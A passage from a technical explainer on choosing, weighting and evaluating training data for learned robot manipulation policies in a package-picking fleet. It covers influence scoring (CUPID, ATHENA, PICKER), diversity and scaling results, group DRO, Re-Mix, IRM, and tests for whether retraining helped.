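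It also puts the soft bag last. In the old logs, a camera on the left always went with a box, so a policy that relies on the camera view will reach for the box with high confidence. Sinha and colleagues write that the most informative inputs to label are those on which the model is most uncertain, but they also warn that classification networks are often confidently wrong on out-of-distribution inputs. An ideal uncertainty measure would flag the soft bag, because "follow the camera view" and "follow the instruction" fit the old data equally well but lead to different actions here. A practical measure may reflect only the rule the network happened to learn.

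A novelty rule might choose a mesh bag first, then the green belt and the snagged strap. That avoids duplicates, but it uses a third of the budget on the green belt, a change of color that makes no difference to the policy. The rule could also miss the soft bag if it compares only images, because this heap looks like many others at depot A and the unusual part is the combination of instruction and camera view.

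The influence rule selects the soft bag and two mesh bags, for an estimated gain of 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.0 points. But gains from similar episodes overlap. If the second mesh bag adds only 0.1 points after the first, the real gain is 1.5, and replacing that bag with the snagged strap would raise it to 1.7. A simple influence ranking can therefore select near-duplicates too.

The effect of training on an episode depends on its actions, so engineers can't use an influence rule to estimate how useful a label would be before they have it. Uncertainty and novelty require only the observations, so engineers can use them to decide what to store or label.

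### Choosing a varied batch to label

In *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications*, Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues (2022) select data using both uncertainty and variety. Their network estimates a satellite's position and orientation from a camera image. Spacecraft have little storage and only brief contact with the ground, and experts may have to label the images, so the limits on storing, sending and labelling data resemble those of a robot fleet.

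Their method, Diverse Subsampling using SCOD, builds on an uncertainty measure whose full name is Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection. The spread of a model's own predictions can be misleading. If operators grip a box at the left end 60% of the time and at the right end 40%, a well-trained policy will be split between the two, but more labels won't change that. SCOD instead estimates how much freedom the training data leaves in the network's weights, and how much that freedom matters for a new input. The full procedure has four steps:

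1. After training, engineers measure how quickly the fit to the training data gets worse as the weights change. If H is this curvature and ε² is the variance assumed for each weight before training, the remaining uncertainty in the weights is Σ = (H + ε⁻²I)⁻¹.
2. For each new image, the software computes a matrix F that describes how sensitive the prediction is to the weights. The uncertainty is approximately Tr(FΣ), the expected change in the prediction when the weights vary as much as the training data allows.
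3. It also represents each image i as a vector Lᵢ. The direction shows which weights affect the prediction, and the length shows how strongly.
4. It looks for a small set of images whose weighted vectors add up to nearly the same total as the whole batch. It builds the set greedily, each time adding the image that best fills the remaining gap.

A network with two weights illustrates the uncertainty measure. Suppose the training data leaves the first weight with a variance of 0.01 and the second with a variance of 1. If an image's prediction is sensitive only to the first weight, with a sensitivity of 4, its uncertainty is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. If it is sensitive only to the second weight, by the same amount, its uncertainty is 4 × 1 = 4.

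Suppose the batch contains two almost identical mesh bags, each with the vector (3, 0), and a snagged strap with the vector (0, 2). The vectors add up to (6, 2). Choosing two examples by length alone would take both bags and leave the second direction uncovered. The greedy procedure takes one bag with a weight of 2, which gives (6, 0). The remaining gap is (0, 2), so it takes the strap next.

Banerjee and colleagues trained their network on 300 simulated images of a satellite against black space. They then gave it 100 batches of 20 images, which also included lens flares, Earth in the background and a growing number of faulty pixels. From each batch, their method selected a varied set of images, and the network trained on these with their true labels. On a scale where labeling nothing scores 0% and labeling everything scores 100%, the method scored about 100% while labeling half of the images.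 Selecting images at random also helped, and selecting those the network was most uncertain about helped more on average, but the method did best for a given labeling limit. When allowed to label up to 75% of the images, it never labeled more than about 60%.

The test was easier in some ways than choosing data for a fleet, because labels arrived before the next batch and the network's predictions didn't affect which images came next. Half is also a large share for a fleet to label. In the phone-packaging run, it would have meant about 4,900 episodes a day.

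Work on robot policies has since moved toward selecting data by influence. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) also tried ranking demonstrations by the policy's uncertainty, its training loss, and the variety of their states or actions. They left these rules out of their main experiments because the rules performed relatively poorly, though the paper gives no figures. This doesn't contradict the satellite result, because they were choosing among finished demonstrations, whereas the satellite images had no labels yet.

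### How CUPID scores a demonstration

CUPID estimates how a policy's performance would change if a particular demonstration were removed from its training set. Measuring this directly requires retraining the policy without that demonstration and testing it again. Fine-tuning π₀ on one task took Agia and colleagues about 15 hours, so retraining once for each of 120 demonstrations would take about 75 days, not counting testing.

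An influence function avoids the retraining. It considers what would happen if a demonstration ξ had a slightly larger weight ε in training, and calculates how fast the policy's expected return J would change:

Ψ(ξ) = dJ/dε = −∇J(π)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ).

Here ∇ℓ(ξ) is the gradient of the training loss on the demonstration, with a minus sign because training moves the parameters against this gradient. H is the curvature of the loss over the whole training set, and its inverse makes the movement small in directions where the other demonstrations already tightly constrain the parameters. ∇J shows which movements would raise the return.

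Nobody can calculate ∇J directly, because it depends on how objects slide, bend and fall. Agia and colleagues estimate it by running the policy and recording the outcomes. If R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and T is the number of steps in an episode, the formula becomes

Ψ(ξ) = average over test episodes of (R / T) × Σ Ψₐ.

Ψₐ is the effect of one step of the demonstration on the probability of one action in the test episode, and the sum covers every pair of steps. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful episodes more likely, and badly if it made the actions in failed episodes more likely.

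Suppose engineers run four test episodes, two of which succeed. For one demonstration of a corner grip, the sums divided by T are 0.2 and 0.1 in the successes and 0.6 and 0.5 in the failures. The demonstration's score is (0.2 + 0.1 − 0.6 − 0.5) / 4 = −0.2. If the training set has 100 demonstrations, removing this one should raise the expected return by about 0.2 / 100 = 0.002. Because the return runs from −1 to 1, that would be a gain of about 0.1 percentage points in the success rate.

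The calculation needs several approximations. The policies in these experiments generate movements by removing noise from random numbers, so the exact probability of an action isn't available. The training loss worked poorly as a substitute, so the team used the size of the network's noise prediction. They also compressed each gradient to 4,000 numbers. The scores are rough, but choosing data only requires ranking helpful demonstrations above harmful ones. In simulation, the rankings settled after 25 to 50 test episodes on two simpler tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder one. The team used 25 episodes on real robots.

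Engineers can use the scores to filter the existing training set, by removing the lowest-scoring demonstrations, or to select the highest-scoring demonstrations from a new batch. Selection is closer to a fleet's usual problem, because new corrections arrive in every round. Either way, engineers still have to decide how many demonstrations to remove or add.

### What CUPID found on real robots

The robot that pulled books from a shelf, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* also describes, comes from the CUPID experiments. It needed the vertical pull when another book lay on top, because a horizontal one would make that book fall. The 120 demonstrations divided as follows:

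| Background | Book alone, horizontal pull | Book on top, vertical pull |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 20 |
| Dark | 0 | 40 |

A policy that looked only at the background would choose the right movement in 100 of the 120 demonstrations. With a white background, the original policy often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44%). CUPID gave low scores to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white because they had made the failed movements more likely. With half of the data filtered out, the policy succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts (84%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

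Another method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish the states in successful test episodes from those in failures. The failures contained a stacked book, so the classifier apparently learned to associate the stacked book with failure. Removing demonstrations that contain a stacked book would take away the examples the policy most needed.

In a second experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations it slid the bin, and in 40 it first lifted the bin and set it down in front of the shelf. The team then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID still produced a useful ranking, because it gave the lowest scores to the demonstrations that contributed most to the failures. The retrained policies succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

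Agia and colleagues also tested a variant that penalizes demonstrations with erratic influence scores. It worked well on tasks such as tying a figure-eight knot, where the main problem was sloppy demonstrations. On a simulated two-armed task, it trained a better policy than the standard version did, using less than a third of the 300 demonstrations. But with the bin, it wrongly penalized the more varied lifting movements as poor quality, and the policy kept sliding.

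Engineers can safely remove more data for some tasks than for others. In a simulated lifting task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance. In another simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

### Cheaper scores

Scoring a dataset with CUPID takes about as much computing time as training the policy. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this time for large models that learn many tasks. The gradient for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million entries, but it is the product of two lists of 1,000 numbers. ATHENA compresses the lists before multiplying them and keeps only the main directions of the curvature. For π₀ and 50 simulated tasks, this cut the calculation from about 8,055 GPU-hours to 26.

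Ranking demonstrations from many tasks together made the selection uneven, because scores from different tasks aren't on the same scale. Xu and colleagues had 120 demonstrations for each of six real tasks and wanted to keep two-thirds of the total. A single ranking kept 115 demonstrations of picking fruit but only 13 of stacking bowls. ATHENA therefore ranks each demonstration twice, once by its effect on its own task and once by its effect on the other tasks, and multiplies the two percentile ranks. A demonstration that ranks above 90% of the others in its task and 50% of those in the second, wider ranking scores about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

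Real robots trained on the two-thirds of the data that ATHENA selected succeeded in 68% of attempts, compared with 60% when trained on all the data and 50% when trained on a random two-thirds. Each figure covers 150 attempts, so the advantage over random selection is clear, but the advantage over using all the data could be chance. In a separate test on a single task, the policy had learned to drag a box whenever it saw certain distracting objects, even when something blocked the way. Selecting the training data with ATHENA raised its success rate from 52% to 74%.

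Both methods still require test episodes, which are expensive on real robots. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) replaces them with a held-out set of demonstrations. It also scores each training step by its largest influence on any held-out step instead of its average influence. A step that helps with only one of 100 held-out steps, by 0.9, has an average influence of 0.009 but a maximum of 0.9. Using the maximum therefore helps keep data for unusual situations, provided the held-out set contains an example. However, a policy that predicts held-out actions well may still fail when it controls a robot.

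Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, go further and calculate no gradients at all. Their method, PICKER, is for adapting a pretrained policy to a new task when engineers have a few demonstrations of that task and many of others. It runs the policy on all of them and records the error at each step, meaning the difference between the predicted movement and the demonstrated one. A candidate gets a high score if the policy represents its situation much like one in the target task and makes an error in the same direction there. For two steps with errors e₁ and e₂, the score is roughly

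similarity of the situations × cos(e₁, e₂).

If two scenes have a similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.8 when their errors point the same way and −0.8 when they point in opposite directions. PICKER compares the policy's predictions with demonstrated actions and doesn't use the policy's confidence, so it can also find cases where the policy is confidently wrong.

On a simulated benchmark, PICKER took about two minutes per task to choose the data and led to a 35.3% success rate. The best of six other methods reached 33.4%, and random selection reached 30.9%. On a second benchmark with the same policy, PICKER did better than random selection, while all six other methods did slightly worse. Jeong and colleagues adapted the other methods themselves and didn't include CUPID, so the comparison isn't neutral. Still, the results suggest that choosing data by a plausible score can easily be no better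 than choosing it at random.

### When conditions change after the scoring

The main objection to influence scores is that they measure a demonstration's value only under the test conditions. Data that seems useless or harmful under those conditions may become useful when the robots face different ones.

In its first round, filtering could remove a demonstration of the slow sideways pull that frees a snagged strap. If a strap snags once in 10,000 picks, 25 test episodes have only a 0.25% chance of including a snag. A sideways pull is the wrong movement when no strap is snagged, so the demonstration's score will be close to zero or negative.

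The bin experiment avoided this problem because the team scored the demonstrations after changing the bin's weight. If they had tested with the original bin, where sliding presumably worked, the sliding demonstrations would have scored higher. Filtering might then have removed many of the 40 lifting demonstrations that the policy later needed. The bookshelf tests are similarly limited because the background was always white.

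Agia and colleagues address this objection only indirectly. Their bin experiment shows that engineers can score the data again after conditions change, even if every new test episode is a failure. They also point out that an unreliable strategy is a property of the demonstrations, so removing it should help other policies too. Data they chose using a small policy did improve π₀, but this addresses a change of model, not a change in the robots' surroundings. For future work, they suggest considering the variety of the chosen set as a whole, as Banerjee and colleagues do.

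PICKER is another partial solution. Engineers choose the target demonstrations, so they can prepare for a change, but only if somebody expects it. If staff at depot A expect mesh bags next month, an operator could record five picks with them now, and engineers could search the older data for demonstrations that should help.

All of these remedies require the older demonstrations to still be in storage. A low influence score is therefore a poor reason to delete a demonstration, though it is a reason to leave it out of the current round. Storing 120 demonstrations at 1.58 GB each would also take only about 190 GB, or 1.2% of what the 96 robots recorded in a day.

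## How data is diversified and weighted across sites

With selection rules, engineers can only choose among episodes that the robots have already recorded. If depots A and B both have gray belts, none of those episodes will show a green one. Engineers can also collect more varied data and change how much each site's data counts in training.

### Diversity, quantity and balance

The diversity of a dataset is the range of conditions it covers for a particular factor, such as the objects, places, viewpoints, robots, operators or ways of doing the task. Quantity is the number of episodes, and balance is how evenly those episodes are spread across conditions. If most of the data comes from depot A, another million picks there would add only quantity. Adding a hundred picks from each of 50 new depots would add much diversity and little quantity, but the dataset would still be unbalanced because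 most picks would come from depot A.

One measure of data diversity is the effective number of conditions, 2ᴴ, where H is the entropy, in bits, of a factor such as site. Ten sites that supply equal amounts of data have an effective number of 10. If depot A supplies 90% of the data and depot B supplies 10%, H is 0.47 bits and the effective number is 1.4. An even split would raise it to 2. Doubling the data from both depots would leave it unchanged, because the measure reflects diversity and balance but not quantity.

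It also counts two depots with identical layouts as fully different. It measures each factor separately, so it misses correlations between them. If depot A handles only boxes under a left-hand camera and depot B only bags under a right-hand one, package type and camera view can each score 2 even though two of the four combinations are missing. A high number also doesn't mean that the variety is useful. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026), which proposes a metric of its own, uses 300 demonstrations, 50 from each of six operators. The effective number of operators is 6, but two of them were inexperienced.

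### More places or more episodes

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) separated the effects of data diversity and quantity, using more than 40,000 demonstrations that people recorded with hand-held grippers. In the main experiments, a robot had to pour water or put a computer mouse on its pad. The team collected data in 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each. They trained policies on data from different numbers of places, using different shares of the demonstrations from each, then tested the policies in eight new places with new objects.

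Scores rose steadily with the number of places. In a version of the experiment with the same object everywhere, they rose even when the total number of demonstrations stayed fixed. Adding demonstrations from the same places stopped helping at about 50 per place (400 in total for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32). Using several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference with 16.

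Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data in as many places as possible, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. Using this method, four people collected all the data for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in one afternoon. The policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts in new places.

The distance from a perfect score roughly followed a power law,

1 − S = βXᵅ,

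where S is the score, X is the number of place-object pairs and α is negative. With 32 pairs, the mouse policy scored 0.933, and the fitted curve predicts 0.99 with 1,191 pairs. On these figures, halving the remaining gap takes nearly four times as many pairs. The prediction stretches a curve through six points far beyond the data, and Lin and colleagues left it untested.

If the pattern holds for package picking, adding more picks from the same two depots to a log of 500,000 would help little, and a modest sample from a third depot would help more. But the experiments measured average scores in ordinary conditions, with 40 trials per policy. They can't show whether extra episodes help with rare failures, such as a strap that snags once in 10,000 picks, because only a large dataset would contain enough examples.

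*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* reports a similar comparison for pretraining. The team took three samples of equal size from a collection of more than a million episodes, pretrained a model on each, and fine-tuned all three models on the same four tasks. The average scores on a real robot were:

| How the team chose 10% of the data | Score |
|---|---|
| A random tenth of the settings, such as a kitchen counter | 0.33 |
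| The tenth of the tasks most relevant to the test | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the episodes from every task | 0.46 |

The broadest sample performed best, even though only 59% of its episodes contained the skills that the test required, compared with 71% for the relevant tasks. When the testers added distractions or changed the objects and surroundings, limiting the settings lowered performance by 0.13, and limiting the skills lowered it by 0.08 to 0.09. That difference is small for 40 trials per condition, but it is consistent with Lin and colleagues' emphasis on places.

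More data still helped when its diversity grew too. The score was 0.47 with a broad sample of 100,000 episodes, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million.

Some aspects of a site need more variation than others. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that backgrounds stop limiting a policy once the data cover them well, while camera position remains the hardest factor. Camera position is easy to vary, however. *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) proposes filming each demonstration with several cameras, which adds viewpoints without adding episodes.

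### Robots, operators and ways of doing the task

Variety among robots seems less necessary in pretraining. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* compares a model pretrained on data from one type of robot with a model pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, which covers 22 types. After fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations per task from a different type of robot, the single-robot model scored 0.43 and the Open X-Embodiment model scored 0.38. In simulation, the Open X-Embodiment model was slightly ahead with 125 demonstrations per task but fell behind with more than 250.

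The single-robot data were also more consistent and of higher quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of robot types. And both models trained on some data from the robot they later controlled. Corrections from a single robot worked badly in the 96-robot experiment, where the test robots had supplied no data.

Operators add variety that a policy may not need, such as differences in speed. The same paper describes a way to even out speed without changing the path of the movement. A small network learns the typical speed for each camera image, and software then speeds up or slows down the recorded movement to match. Doing this in both pretraining and fine-tuning raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as using 2.5 times more pretraining data.

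*EgoVerse* (2026), a study of videos of people at work, found that adding demonstrators steadily improved results, which seems to contradict this. But the study measured how well a model predicted the movements of people who weren't in its training data. A robot arm doesn't have to imitate a new operator, so this benefit may not carry over to a depot.

Varied paths can help up to a point. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) describes real-robot tests with five levels of variety in movement shape. A policy trained with too little variety can't recover when the starting position changes, while one trained with too much has several incompatible ways of doing the task and may blend them, for example by aiming between two good grips. More consistent demonstrations worked better in larger datasets, because those datasets already covered many starting positions.

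A fleet with a large log should therefore probably vary the conditions but standardize how operators respond to them. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) adds that operators' actions must be consistent given what the policy observes. An operator who always lifts loose-bottomed boxes slowly is consistent, but if the policy's observations don't show the bottom of the box, the lifting speed appears to vary for no reason.

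### Planning the next collection

General rules don't tell the staff at depot B whether to spend next week varying the lighting or the height of the belt. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate the value of each option from data the team already has:

1. The team starts with demonstrations that each vary one factor.
2. They remove all the demonstrations for one factor, then put them back in stages, training and testing a policy at each stage.
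3. They fit a power law to the success rates and extend it to the number of demonstrations they can afford.
4. They repeat this for the other factors and spend the budget where the predicted gain is largest.

Suppose depot B has 60 demonstrations with varied lighting and 60 with varied belt heights. A policy trained without the lighting demonstrations succeeds 50% of the time, and adding them back in batches of 20 raises success to 56%, 61% and 64%. A policy trained without the belt-height demonstrations succeeds 62% of the time, and adding them back raises success to the same 64%, since both policies then use all the data. Extrapolating the two curves predicts that 20 more demonstrations would add about 2.5 points if they varied the lighting and 0.4 points if they varied the belt height.

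In simulation, with 100 demonstrations to collect, this method led to an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 55.4% when the demonstrations were split equally among the factors and 58.5% when they all went to the factor with the lowest success rate. More data doesn't always improve performance on the weakest factor. On real robots, the method beat the alternatives by up to 26%. When Zha and colleagues fine-tuned π₀, varying the visual factors helped most, while more variation in the positions of objects and robots added little.

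Producing the curves takes a lot of training and testing. Five factors required 12 policies even after the team combined factors into pairs, and each real policy needed about 15 trials. With so few trials, one extra success moves a point on the curve by almost 7 percentage points. A less laborious version replaces the trials with a measure of similarity between the policy's internal representations of the training scenes and those of the target scenes, and it chose data nearly as well.

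*It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) also avoids robot trials. It alters recorded images in ways that shouldn't change the task and checks which alterations change the policy's actions. Either approach can rank only the factors that someone thought to vary.

### When one site supplies most of the data

Suppose depot A supplies 90% of the data and its arms fail in 2% of picks, while depot B supplies 10% and its arms fail in 20%. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If the company then splits the work evenly, the average becomes (2% + 20%) / 2 = 11%, even though neither the policy nor the depots have changed.

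Ordinary training contributes to this problem because it minimizes the average loss over the log. A more even policy might fail in 4% of picks at A and 10% at B. Its average failure rate on the log would be 4.6%, so ordinary training would select the current policy instead. If the work were split evenly between the two sites, the more even policy would fail in only 7% of picks.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of the worst group instead:

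min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. It would prefer the more even policy, because 10% is lower than 20%. Whatever share of the work each depot gets, that policy's average can't exceed 10%.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give a practical algorithm. Applied to the depots, with failure rates standing in for losses, it works like this:

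1. Both depots start with a weight of 0.5.
2. The software measures the current losses, 0.02 at A and 0.20 at B.
3. It multiplies each weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With η = 1, A's weight falls to 0.455 and B's rises to 0.545.
4. It updates the policy, with each depot's examples counting in proportion to its weight.
5. It returns to step 2.

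If the losses never changed, B's weight would reach 0.86 after ten rounds. In practice, B's loss should fall as its weight grows, and weight shifts back toward A if A becomes the worse depot. Real training uses a much smaller step size, so the weights move gradually.

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on images and text. In one test, a network had to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds when most waterbirds appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The team compared group DRO with ordinary training and with a simpler remedy, drawing equally from every group. The accuracy on the worst group was:

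| Task | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair color in portraits | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO reduced average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points compared with ordinary training. On the two image tasks, equal sampling achieved most of Group DRO's improvement, so an engineer might reasonably try equal sampling first.

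Group DRO works poorly if the network memorizes its training data, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and no group stands out as the worst. On the portraits, a network that had memorized its training data had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with either ordinary training or group DRO. Group DRO did better than ordinary training only when the team stopped training early or strongly penalized large network weights. Robot policies can memorize small datasets too, so the same precautions apply.

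### Learning the weights for robot data

A high loss may mean that no policy could predict the actions any better. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives an example with two data sources. One is so noisy that no policy can get its loss below 0.90. The other has a loss of 0.60, which training could reduce to 0.20. Group DRO would put all the weight on the noisy source, where training can't reduce the loss. Depot B could have the same problem if most of its failures come from suction-cup wear that the robot can't sense.

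Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, therefore use the excess loss,

L_g(θ) − L_g(θ_ref),

where θ_ref is a reference policy that they trained in the ordinary way. In the example from *ProMix*, the reference has losses of 0.90 and 0.50. The excess is then 0 for the noisy source and 0.10 for the other, so the weight moves to the source where learning is possible.

Re-Mix first converts every dataset's actions to a common scale, and the choice of scaling method matters. When Hejna and colleagues mixed real demonstrations with random actions, a crude scaling gave the random actions 94% of the weight, while a better one gave them 16%. Re-Mix then trains the reference policy, stopping before the policy memorizes any dataset, and runs group DRO on the excess loss. Finally, it trains a new policy in the ordinary way, sampling each dataset according to its average weight during the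 DRO run.

On 11 datasets with 350,000 demonstrations, Re-Mix did 38% better on average than sampling each dataset in proportion to its size, and 32% better than weights chosen by human experts. Each average covers four tasks with ten trials each, so the exact margins are uncertain. On another collection, where the groups were different scenes with the same type of robot, the weights made no notable difference until the team cut the data to a quarter of its original size.

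The learned weights halved the training share of a dataset of successful attempts that robots had collected autonomously. That may be a warning for fleets, whose logs are largely of this kind. But the method also more than quadrupled the share of a dataset with an unusual distribution of actions, which Hejna and colleagues acknowledge may not be desirable.

Sima and colleagues repeated the comparison on about 9,500 real episodes from seven sources, half of them from a single table-wiping task. They also ran the weight search on small networks, which took 11 hours of GPU time. A full-scale search for a model with 7 billion parameters would have taken 192. The success rates were:

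| Weighting | Average | Worst source |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 64.1% | 47.2% |
| Equal for every source | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Re-Mix | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| ProMix without a reference policy | 72.4% | 54.2% |

The gap between ProMix and Re-Mix is within the margin of error, but both clearly beat fixed weights. ProMix includes a term that discourages very uneven weights. Without that term, almost all the weight went to one source, and success on the worst source fell to 48.7%, lower than with equal weights.

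Excess loss can miss poor performance at small sites. If the reference policy has learned depot B badly because B supplied only 10% of the data, its loss there is high, and an equally bad new policy has no excess loss. The method then treats B as already learned. Sima and colleagues make the related point that the reference must be competent on every source.

Weights that work well for existing data are also not a good guide for collecting new data. When Zha and colleagues used Re-Mix to decide which factors to vary next, the resulting policies averaged 47.2% in simulation, compared with 55.4% for an equal split. On real tasks, Re-Mix either weighted the factors nearly equally or gave too little weight to the ones that mattered.

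### Relations that hold at every site

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced IRM, a method that uses site labels to look for relations that stay the same across sites. It looks for a representation Φ of the input such that the same predictor w, applied to Φ, is the best possible at every site. This means w must minimize Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) for every site e, where Rᵉ is the average loss at that site.

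Suppose an arm has to choose between a top grip and a side grip. A package's shape indicates the right grip 75% of the time at both depot A and depot B, while the color of its tape indicates the right grip 90% of the time at A and 80% at B. In an even mix of data from the two depots, tape color is right 85% of the time, so ordinary training would rely on it heavily. IRM would reject tape color because the best prediction from it has 90% confidence at A and 80% at B, and no single predictor can match both. It would accept shape, which is equally reliable at both depots. At a new depot where tape color was right only 10% of the time, a policy that used shape could still be right 75% of the time.

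This result is hard to achieve in practice. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the main guarantee covers only linear models and requires sufficiently varied sites. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) extends the idea to behavior cloning by using the policy's imitation loss for Rᵉ. But according to *Masked Imitation Learning* (2022), creating a set of environments that captures every variation in the false cues is especially difficult in robotics.

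The best-known objection comes from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who also coauthored the original IRM paper. Their study, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best of them. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since nobody can tune a model on a site they haven't seen.

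Later results on their benchmark support them. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports accuracies, averaged over five datasets, of 63.3% for ordinary training, 61.6% for IRM and 60.9% for group DRO. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports results for the same three methods on colored digits, where the link between color and label reversed at the new site. Their accuracies were 21.1%, 21.5% and 21.2%, so all of them relied on color. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes one possible reason, that the extra penalty in such methods makes the model fit its training data less well.

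The objection is stronger against IRM than against group DRO, because the benchmark tests models on a completely new site and group DRO is meant to handle only new mixtures of known groups. A company that moves work from depot A to depot B needs a model that can handle such a new mixture.

The robot evidence mostly fits the objection too. Re-Mix and ProMix use group DRO only to choose the mixture, then train the final policy in the ordinary way. Kim and colleagues succeeded with an invariance objective, but they created the necessary variation by altering images. Sinha and colleagues observe that performance in new conditions often improves most with larger models, larger and more diverse datasets, and known invariances that engineers build in.

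### What site labels miss

Site labels are most useful when sites differ in the factor that causes failures. For example, if mesh bags cause failures and depot B handles most of these bags, giving B's data more weight also gives mesh bags more weight.

Group DRO and IRM don't help when a false cue works at every site. Suppose depot A records only boxes, with a left-hand camera, and depot B records only bags, with a right-hand camera. The camera view then always predicts the package type. Neither depot has a high loss for Group DRO to reduce, and the cue meets IRM's criterion because it holds at both depots. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by defining groups as combinations of class and background, such as waterbirds on land, but that requires at least a few examples of each combination. The depots have no bags recorded from the left or boxes recorded from the right, so they need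 bridging data that includes these combinations.

A site's average failure rate can also hide a group of picks that fail much more often. Suppose 5% of depot A's picks happen at night under poor lighting and 21% of those fail, compared with 1% of the daytime picks. A's overall failure rate is still 2%, so group DRO would put most of its weight on B, even though A's night picks fail slightly more often than B's average pick. Labeling the data by site and shift would reveal the problem.

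Each added label splits the data into smaller groups, which makes their measured failure rates less reliable. Twenty depots, three shifts and ten package types make 600 groups, so 60,000 labeled picks would provide only 100 per group. Even if the true failure rate were 2% in every group, two or three groups would probably show seven or more failures by chance, and group DRO would give them extra weight although they were no worse than the others. It is safer to use a few labels that failure reports have already linked to a problem, such as lighting or package type, than to split the data in every possible way.

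## How to test whether a retraining round helped

After engineers at depots A and B train a new version of the policy, their quickest check is to measure how closely it predicts the actions in fresh logs that they kept out of training. A lower error on these logs is weak evidence that the arms will drop fewer packages.

Accuracy at predicting the actions in fresh logs doesn't reliably show whether retraining helped. Fresh logs contain the same false cues as the old ones, so a policy that relies on the camera view instead of the instruction can still predict the new picks perfectly. The old policy also produced most of the recorded actions. If it gripped boxes at the left end 90% of the time, a new version that grips whichever end is free will match the log less often and appear worse.

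*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several widely used vision-language-action models and found that prediction error correlated poorly with success on a real robot. Even when the error falls as a policy improves, the size of the drop can be misleading. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier and a later version of a towel-folding policy. The later version's prediction error was only 16% lower, but it succeeded in 92% of 50 attempts, compared with 56% for the earlier version.

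### Four tests and the mistakes they catch

Suppose the engineers measure success in robot trials instead, with these invented results:

| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picks at A and B | 96% | 98% |
| Picks at depot C, which supplied no data | 91% | 91% |
| Bags at depot A and boxes at depot B | 60% | 35% |
| Night picks at depot A | 79% | 74% |
| Cardboard tubes, which the old version handled well | 97% | 88% |

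Someone who looked only at ordinary picks would release the new version.

Engineers need to keep all the data from a site, a robot or a period out of training and use it for testing, because a random tenth of the log includes picks from the same heaps as the training picks. If the policy was retrained on data from depots A and B, testing it on data from depot C shows whether it has only become more familiar with A and B. Testing on a held-out robot shows whether the policy depends on one machine's calibration, and testing on a later period shows whether it can handle changes such as suction-cup wear.

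A held-out site also becomes less informative with use. If engineers try ten versions at depot C, with 100 picks each, and all ten truly succeed 90% of the time, the best score will average about 94%. It is safer to choose among versions at one held-out site and measure the chosen version at another.

A swap test checks for false cues by changing one factor that shouldn't affect the right action and keeping everything else the same. Depot A's logs contain only boxes seen from the left, and depot B's contain only bags seen from the right. Asking for bags at A combines a familiar package with a familiar view, so a drop in success is more likely to come from a false cue than from an unfamiliar image. The type of failure also helps identify the cause. An arm that picks up a box when asked for a bag is probably following the camera view, while an arm that drops the right bag may have a different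 problem.

Changing several factors at once makes the result hard to interpret. Snyder and colleagues tested a spill-cleaning policy with a white towel and a short blue mug, then with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. Success fell from 80% to 28%. The towel's pattern or the mug's color or height could be responsible, and a taller mug may need a different movement.

Testing each group separately reveals losses that the average hides, such as the one on night picks, but it also raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 groups and a 5% risk in each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to have got worse when none has. Dividing the 5% by the number of groups keeps the overall risk below 5%, but requires more trials per group.

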